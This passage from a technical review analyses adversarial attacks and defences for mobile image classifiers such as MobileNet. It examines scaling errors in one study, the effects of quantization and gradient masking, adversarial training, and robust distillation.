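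They varied the strength of the blur and MobileNetV2's recovery rate stayed low, which they take as evidence for an architectural cause. This test changes the defence, not the network. To explain the low rate, they suggest that filtering channels separately makes adversarial patterns harder to remove, and that ResNet50's shortcuts carry clean information past the damage. But MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 have shortcuts too. Dbouk and Shanbhag also converted ResNet-18 to separate channel filtering with almost no change in its behaviour, so separate filtering can't be enough to produce the effect.

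### One ε on two scales

The image-quality figures in the same paper suggest that the networks didn't receive equal perturbations. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(range of colour values / root-mean-square change)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a fainter change to the image, and halving the change adds about 6 decibels (dB). At ε = 0.1, the reported PSNR is 20.19 dB for ResNet50 and 26.28 dB for MobileNetV2, so ResNet50's images changed about twice as much as MobileNetV2's.

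A likely reason is that the attack used two scales for colour values. An ε of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, but only 12.75 steps if they run from −1 to 1, because that range is twice as wide. The paper gives −1 to 1 as the range for every network, but ResNet50's figures fit 0 to 1.

The numbers fit almost exactly if the software also dropped the decimals when it saved each picture. For MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.01, each value moves up or down by 1.275 steps, so a value of 100 becomes either 101.275, saved as 101, or 98.725, saved as 98. Half of the values therefore change by one step and half by two, which gives a root-mean-square change of 1.58 and a PSNR of 44.15 dB. The table shows the same calculation for every budget.

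| ε | ResNet50, reported | ResNet50, calculated for 0 to 1 | MobileNetV2, reported | MobileNetV2, calculated for −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.16 dB | 51.14 dB | 51.16 dB | 51.14 dB |
| 0.01 | 40.04 dB | 40.00 dB | 44.18 dB | 44.15 dB |
| 0.05 | 26.28 dB | 26.19 dB | 31.91 dB | 31.85 dB |
| 0.1 | 20.19 dB | 20.00 dB | 26.28 dB | 26.19 dB |

The reported values are all slightly higher, as expected, because black and white pixels have less room to change.

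This mismatch doesn't explain why ResNet50 recovered better. At ε = 0.001, dropping the decimals makes the saved pictures equally distorted. If the networks received unrounded pictures instead, ResNet50's perturbation was the larger one, as it was at the other budgets. But the mismatch makes it invalid to compare recovery rates at the same nominal ε, and it shows that the scaling was wrong at least once.

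### EfficientNet-B0 and the blank picture

EfficientNet-B0's PSNR was 4.56 dB at every ε. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 151 pixel levels on a 0–255 scale, but the largest budget allows only 25.5. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to scaling inside the network and exclude it from their quality analysis, but keep the model's attack and recovery rates. Scaling inside a network can't alter the input image. A PSNR this low means that the two compared images were on different scales or that one had lost nearly all of its content.

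Keras, the programming library they used, makes this an easy mistake. Its ready-made networks expect different inputs:

| Network in Keras | Expected input | What a green value of 200 should become |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | −1 to 1 | 0.57 |
| ResNet50 | 0 to 255, minus the average of each colour, in reverse colour order | 83.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0 to 255, which the network rescales itself | 200 |

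EfficientNet-B0 takes pixel values up to 255. If the attack code adds its perturbation to a picture on that scale and then clips the result to between −1 and 1, the correct range for MobileNetV2, every value above 1 becomes 1 and EfficientNet-B0 receives an almost uniformly black picture.

The network would then misclassify nearly everything at any ε, and blurring or compression would not restore the object. The reported attack success rate was indeed between 99.4% and 100% at every budget. The PSNR also roughly fits, since a photograph with an average brightness of 45% and a standard deviation of 27% has a PSNR of 5.6 dB against a black picture and 4.3 dB against a white one.

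This is an inference from the published numbers, and the error could be confined to the PSNR calculation, but the recovery rates make that less likely. After median filtering, EfficientNet-B0 still recognised 55.2% of the clean pictures but none of the 500 attacked ones. If the attack had changed the pictures by only a fraction of a step, the filter would have altered them far more than the attack did, and the model should have recognised a few of them.

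A blank picture would also explain the finding behind the paper's proposal to detect attacks by preprocessing. Mukta and colleagues found that preprocessing often changed the network's prediction on clean pictures but almost never corrected it on attacked ones. Blurring a blank picture leaves it blank, so the prediction would stay wrong. Separately, their detection rule flags pictures whose output changes a lot, so it would reject clean pictures and accept attacked ones if clean outputs really change more than adversarial ones.

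Scaling may explain the perfect transfer between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 too. For Keras's ResNet50, an image scaled to between −1 and 1 is almost the same as a uniform patch of average colour. Conversely, an image scaled for ResNet50 has values in the tens or hundreds, far outside the range MobileNetV2 was trained on. Either mistake would produce a success rate near 100% at any ε. Mukta and colleagues instead take the perfect transfer as evidence against explanations based on gradients.

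Some of the full-access results also look too strong. At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a step, FGSM fooled ResNet50 on 94.2% of pictures, while Kurakin and colleagues report 63% to 69% on ImageNet with budgets about eight or more times larger. Enlarged Tiny ImageNet pictures are blurry and may lie close to the model's decision boundaries, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### A test that would settle the matter

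To test whether depthwise convolution makes MobileNet easier or harder to fool, an experimenter could start with Howard and colleagues' two versions of the network, one with standard convolutions and one with depthwise separable convolutions. Both need the same training images, training procedure and input size.

A single training run of each version isn't enough. Suppose that transferred attacks fool the standard version on 42% of pictures and the separable version on 37%, averaged over ten runs of each. If the runs of each version typically differ from their average by two points, the five-point gap has an uncertainty of about 0.9 points and is convincing. If they differ by eight points, the uncertainty is about 3.6 points and the gap may be due to chance. Many of the component effects reported so far are between one and four points, with no measure of how much the runs vary.

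To control for the one-point difference in accuracy between the two versions, the experimenter could also stop training the more accurate one when its accuracy equals the other's, and count only pictures that every copy classifies correctly. Measuring the margins on those pictures would show whether the two versions are still unequal.

Several surrogates are necessary because the success of transferred attacks depends heavily on which surrogate is used. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that this success is strongly correlated with both the smoothness of the surrogate's loss and its similarity to the target. A reasonable set would be a ResNet, a VGG network, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, plus extra copies of both MobileNet versions that never serve as targets.

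The extra copies make it possible to tell alignment from sensitivity. These are invented success rates for two possible outcomes:

| Surrogate | Outcome 1, standard target | Outcome 1, separable target | Outcome 2, standard target | Outcome 2, separable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MobileNet | 60% | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Separable MobileNet | 50% | 60% | 55% | 65% |

In the first outcome, each surrogate works best against targets of its own type, so the component changes how well surrogate and target align, and neither version is more robust in general. In the second, the separable target is easier to fool with either surrogate, which suggests that it is more sensitive. Testing with only the standard surrogate would show opposite effects in the two cases without revealing the cause of either.

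In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used part of this design to test how well adversarial examples transfer between three versions of Inception v3. Two differed only in their random starting weights, and the third used the activation function ELU instead of ReLU. The first two show how much transfer varies when no component changes. The same procedure would work for SqueezeNet's shortcuts and squeeze layers and for hard-swish in MobileNetV3-Large, since replacing hard-swish with ReLU barely changes that model's accuracy.

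The attack code should apply the budget before each network's own preprocessing, and the experiment should include a run with a budget of zero. Reporting PSNR would provide another check. With a budget of 4/255, PSNR can't be lower than 36.1 dB, so a lower value means the scaling is wrong.

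## What quantization and adversarial training change

When Awad and colleagues attacked MobileNetV3-Large with examples from four standard surrogates, it lost an average of 75.5% of its accuracy. After adversarial training, the same architecture lost 25.7%. Replacing it with ResNet152 under standard training reduced the average loss by only 8.8 points, so training can matter far more than the choice between these two architectures.

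Quantization also does not change the architecture, and some apps contain eight-bit models. Its effect on transferred attacks is harder to determine, but it is probably small at eight bits.

### Rounding to eight bits

Networks normally compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are so closely spaced that rounding hardly matters. An eight-bit layer can output only 256 different values. If its outputs run from 0 to 5.1, these values are 0.02 apart, and the layer rounds every output to the nearest one. If an attack raises two of the outputs by 0.004 each, rounding either removes each increase or enlarges it to 0.02.

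| Clean output | After rounding | Attacked output | After rounding | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.003 | 1.00 | 1.007 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.008 | 1.00 | 1.012 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

When quantization rounds a model's outputs to levels 0.02 apart, a change of 0.004 vanishes if it crosses no rounding threshold and becomes five times larger if it crosses one. If the outputs fall evenly between levels, the change crosses a threshold one time in five, so its average size stays the same.

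Suppose the next layer adds up 100 such values, each with a weight of 0.1, and the attack has raised every value by 0.004. Without rounding, the sum rises by 0.04. With rounding, about 20 of the values jump by 0.02 and the rest don't move, so the sum still rises by about 0.04. If the next layer has the same spacing, that is two full steps, too much for its rounding to remove. A perturbation spread over many values can therefore survive eight-bit rounding and grow through the layers, even though most of the individual changes disappear.

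Three-bit rounding is much more erratic than eight-bit rounding. The same layer would have eight levels, 0.73 apart, and only about one value in 180 would cross a rounding threshold. More often than not the sum wouldn't change, but a single crossing would move it by 0.073. Experiments with very few bits are therefore a poor guide to eight-bit networks.

The image itself offers little protection, since a budget of 8/255 moves a colour value by eight whole steps.

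### Early experiments with one to five bits

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) rounded the activations (the outputs of each layer) in a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, then attacked the network using FGSM with full access and a budget of 8/255.

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
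| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

Five-bit rounding barely reduced clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples shifted the first layer's outputs, with and without three-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the shift for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger budgets. The shift also grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits.

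Their remedy, which they call defensive quantization, discourages layers from amplifying changes. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, the layer preserves the overall size of any change that passes through it. With β at 0.001, the five-bit network kept 51.8% accuracy under attack and the unrounded network kept 49.1%, so most of the improvement over 39.3% came from the penalty.

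Lin and colleagues also tested attacks computed on a separately trained VGG-16, and write that their method consistently improves accuracy under them. Their CIFAR-10 results without adversarial training contradict this. At 8/255, a one-bit network with the penalty had 53% accuracy under direct FGSM, compared with 39% for the ordinary 32-bit network. Under transferred attacks, the one-bit network did worse than the 32-bit network, with 59% compared with 63% for FGSM and 50% compared with 64% for PGD. The penalty may have aligned the network's gradients better with those of VGG-16. On house numbers, the version with the penalty did slightly better under transferred attacks.

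Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, studied how adversarial examples transfer from a 32-bit network to networks with one to four bits. They quantized either the weights alone or both weights and activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under the basic iterative method with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

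| Bits | Weights only, direct attack | Weights only, transferred | Weights and activations, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 28% | 64% |
| 2 | 8% | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% | 38% |
| 4 | 8% | 27% | 26% |

Clean accuracy was 87% or 88% for every network except the one with one-bit weights and activations, which reached 79%. The weight-only networks were roughly four times as accurate under transferred attacks as under direct ones. Bernhard and colleagues suggest this is because rounding can map a clean value and an attacked value to the same level, and because the cosine similarity between the gradients of networks with different bit widths was close to zero.

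One-bit weights didn't block more attacks than four-bit weights, as they should have if rounding the weights blocked the attacks. Bernhard and colleagues trained the networks separately, and separately trained networks have different gradients even when all of them use 32 bits. Testing the attacks on a second, separately trained 32-bit network would have shown how much of the lost transfer was due to quantization. The low cosines between the networks' gradients are also inconclusive, because even 0.1 would be substantial alignment for CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

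One defence tries to exploit the poor transfer of adversarial examples between networks of different precision. Five networks, with precision ranging from 32 bits down to one, classify each image, and the system answers only if at least four agree. On CIFAR-10, it declined to answer for 13% of clean images, and 56% of the adversarial examples computed on the 32-bit network still produced a wrong answer.

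### When rounding hides the gradient

The network with one-bit weights and activations is less robust than its 64% accuracy under transferred attacks suggests. The same attack computed directly on that network should do more damage, but it left accuracy at 66%. SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole image, reduced accuracy to 16%, so harmful perturbations existed that the first attack had failed to find.

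Quantization can cause *gradient masking*, where an attack that relies on gradients gets no useful direction from them, even if the image lies close to a decision boundary. This happens because a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Query attacks can have the same problem. ZOO, for example, estimates a slope by raising and lowering a single colour value by a small amount h and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 2h. The estimate is zero if both outputs round to the same level, but 100 if they round to neighbouring levels 0.02 apart and h is 0.0001. In Bernhard and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, networks with rounded activations kept 56% to 83% accuracy under ZOO, while those with only rounded weights fell to 0%.

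The Carlini–Wagner attack left at most 11% in either case. It used a straight-through estimator, which rounds values when the network classifies an image but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

Transferred attacks are a useful check for gradient masking, because the surrogate's gradient doesn't depend on the target's rounding. Lin and colleagues ran this check on three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained VGG-16 as the surrogate. Two of the versions had two-bit activations, one limited by tanh and the other by ReLU6.

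| Version | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Two bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| Two bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh version is 20 points more robust than the unquantized network against direct attacks alone. But an attacker with full access could also use the transferred examples, which would hold the tanh version's accuracy to 61.57% or less. The ReLU6 version shows no sign of masking and no gain in robustness.

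### Eight-bit networks for microcontrollers

More recent studies test 8-bit networks, and one of them includes a MobileNet. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, attacked networks for microcontrollers, which are much cheaper and less powerful than phone processors. They rounded the networks to 8 or 16 bits after training. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used two of the same tasks. In one, the original MobileNet with a width multiplier of 0.25 decides whether a picture contains a person.

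Huckelberry and colleagues used the target to label 50,000 pictures and trained a surrogate to reproduce the labels. They then used FGSM and PGD to compute adversarial examples on the surrogate, with a budget of 8/255. The table compares the results with those of two query attacks by Costa and Pinto that use the target's output scores. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Attack on MobileNet | Eight-bit target | 32-bit target |
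|---|---|---|
| FGSM from surrogate | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |
| PGD from surrogate | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
| ZOO | 91.0% → 84.0% | 91.3% → 54.0% |
| Square Attack | 91.0% → 86.0% | 91.3% → 37.6% |

Quantization made hardly any difference to the surrogate attacks. With 1,000 test pictures, the gaps between the eight-bit and 32-bit targets could be due to chance. But under Square Attack, the 32-bit network lost 54 points and the eight-bit one only five. If the target rounds its scores to 256 levels, many changes that would help the attack probably don't show up in those scores. That would make adversarial changes harder to find, even though the eight-bit network would be no more resistant to them.

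The other task supports this interpretation. On a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy after Square Attack was 82.3% at eight bits and 6.1% at 32 bits. After PGD from the surrogate, it was 38.0% at eight bits and 40.2% at 32 bits. Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of both versions to below 8%, but it made much larger changes to the images for the eight-bit version, up to 0.08 compared with 0.01. Either the eight-bit version has somewhat wider margins or Boundary Attack also searches it less efficiently.

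The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues worked about equally well at both precisions, so their results don't support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The query attacks they compared it with differed in success between precisions.

The modest losses at both precisions don't necessarily mean that their person detector is hard to fool. They attribute the small losses to the task, because a network with only two categories has no third one to choose by mistake. But their surrogates were only 70% to 72% accurate on that task, and more accurate ones might have caused larger losses.

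This experiment also required queries to train the surrogates. Costa and Pinto tested the effect of quantization more directly by computing adversarial examples on a 32-bit network and running them on an eight-bit copy of it. They report that the examples transferred poorly, and attribute this to rounding and misaligned gradients.

*AERIAL* (2026) reports nearly perfect transfer of adversarial examples in small networks that classify recordings of brain activity. One of them, EEGNet, uses depthwise separable convolutions, as MobileNet does. An eight-bit EEGNet had 22.57% accuracy on examples computed on that same network and 22.78% on examples computed on the 32-bit original. The gradient of a version trained with simulated eight-bit rounding had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the 32-bit network's gradient. On a real chip that ran the networks in eight bits where possible, EEGNet's predictions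 for attacked recordings matched those from the simulation 97.84% of the time.

Differences between the attacks may explain the disagreement. Rounding could easily undo an attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, but is less likely to undo one that uses the whole perturbation budget. This fits Costa and Pinto's finding that quantization weakens small perturbations and can amplify larger ones. An experimenter could settle the question for MobileNetV3 by rounding its public weights to eight bits and testing both kinds of adversarial example on the quantized model.

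### Adversarially trained MobileNets

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over training images of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The inner maximum is the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. Finding it with PGD takes several extra gradient computations per weight update. Awad and colleagues used a cheaper method, free adversarial training, which goes through these steps four times for each batch of images:

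1. The network classifies the images with the current perturbation added.
2. A single round of backpropagation computes the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. The weights change to lower the loss, while each colour value moves by 0.6/255 to raise it, within a budget of 2/255.

They then attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of full-access PGD on 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD at 2/255 | Relative loss at 2/255 | PGD at 5/255 |
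|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.3 million | 59.99% | 29.58% | 50.7% | 6.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 58.52% | 29.97% | 48.8% | 6.87% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6 million | 56.59% | 27.41% | 51.6% | 5.05% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 million | 58.81% | 29.83% | 49.3% | 6.30% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 64.66% | 34.82% | 46.1% | 7.94% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 60.59% | 31.49% | 48.0% | 8.15% |

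At 2/255, MobileNetV3-Large was less than two points behind ResNet50, which has nearly five times as many parameters, and within half a point of the original MobileNet and MobileNetV2. Inverted residuals, squeeze-and-excitation and hard-swish together therefore made little difference, although their separate effects may have cancelled out. EfficientNet-B0 did about five points better with a similar number of parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the MobileNets' results.

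Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On the 2,000 images in Awad and colleagues' transfer tests, MobileNetV3-Large fell from 73.05% to 57.15%, and ResNet152 from 72.80% to 61.05%. MobileNetV3-Large lost about four points more, possibly because it has too little capacity to fit both clean and altered images well. The training recipe may also suit it less, since Awad and colleagues didn't add the usual random image distortions when they trained their convolutional networks.

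### Transfer depends on how the surrogate was trained

Awad and colleagues attacked both versions of MobileNetV3-Large from both versions of each surrogate, using MIG with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the target's accuracy.

| Surrogate | Standard target, standard surrogate | Standard target, adversarially trained surrogate | Adversarially trained target, standard surrogate | Adversarially trained target and surrogate |
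|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.05% | 73.05% | 57.15% | 57.15% |
| DenseNet121 | 18.60% | 11.60% | 44.60% | 9.80% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.35% | 5.85% | 38.85% | 5.00% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.30% | 11.05% | 43.45% | 6.85% |
| ViT-Tiny | 26.25% | 18.20% | 42.85% | 15.35% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy but more than made up for the loss against attacks crafted on standard surrogates. It also narrowed the gap in average relative loss between MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet152 from 8.8 points to 3.2.

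Adversarial training no longer protected the target when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. The adversarially trained MobileNetV3-Large kept between 5.00% and 15.35% accuracy, slightly less than the standard version in every case. Adversarial training also made three of the four surrogates, all but EfficientNet-B0, more effective against the standard target. Awad and colleagues warn that publishing the weights of robust networks could make other networks easier to attack.

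They suggest that adversarially trained networks learn to rely on the same broad features. In their example, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 recognises an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the standard version relies on feather texture and the background. An attack on features that many networks share should transfer well. The explanation is plausible, but a few pictures from one architecture aren't enough to establish it.

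Awad and colleagues trained the networks to resist changes of up to 2/255 but attacked them with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large. Direct PGD had already reduced the adversarially trained MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy to 6.30% at 5/255, so the network had little chance of withstanding a well-aligned attack at 16/255.

Direct attacks give a rough idea of how well the surrogates' perturbations aligned with the target. At 16/255, the standard surrogates did about as much damage as direct PGD at 1/255, which left 43.89%. The three adversarially trained convolutional surrogates did about as much as direct PGD at 4/255 or 5/255, which left 11.19% and 6.30%. The comparison is loose because the attacks and test pictures differ, but it suggests that perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates align much better with an adversarially trained target, though they still waste most of the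 perturbation budget.

These results don't show that adversarial training fails within the budget it was designed for. A fair test would repeat the transfer attacks at 2/255, where the adversarially trained surrogates might lose their advantage.

A developer would probably also quantize such a network before putting it in an app. Costa and Pinto found that defences applied during training, including adversarial training, moved the decision boundary further from the images on average, and that this held after quantization. In Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, two-bit rounding with ReLU6 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points under direct PGD and by 6.1 under transferred PGD. Eight-bit rounding is much finer and should lower accuracy less.

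### Learning robustness from a larger network

Distillation is another way to train a small network. The small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" network gives for each picture, such as 70% wolf and 25% husky, instead of only the correct label.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) tested whether student models inherit a teacher's robustness. The teachers were ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, and the attack was 20 steps of PGD with full access to the model. A teacher with standard training had 94.75% accuracy on clean images but 0.0% under attack, and its students weren't robust either. An adversarially trained teacher had 76.54% clean accuracy and 44.46% under attack. Its students acquired most of that robustness, even though they were trained only on clean images.

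This would suit a network such as MobileNetV2, because one robust teacher could serve many students without adversarially training each of them. *ProARD* (2025) also aims to produce a wide range of robust students. Training can also include adversarial examples, where the student learns to give an altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

Full-access results on CIFAR-10 don't show how well a distilled MobileNetV2 would resist transferred attacks. Its teacher could be an unusually good surrogate, since a student that imitates the teacher's outputs may end up with similar gradients. An experimenter could test this by attacking the student with adversarial examples made on its teacher and on a second robust network with the same architecture as the teacher but different starting weights. If the teacher's examples fooled the student clearly more often at the same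 budget, developers would have a reason to keep the teacher's weights private.
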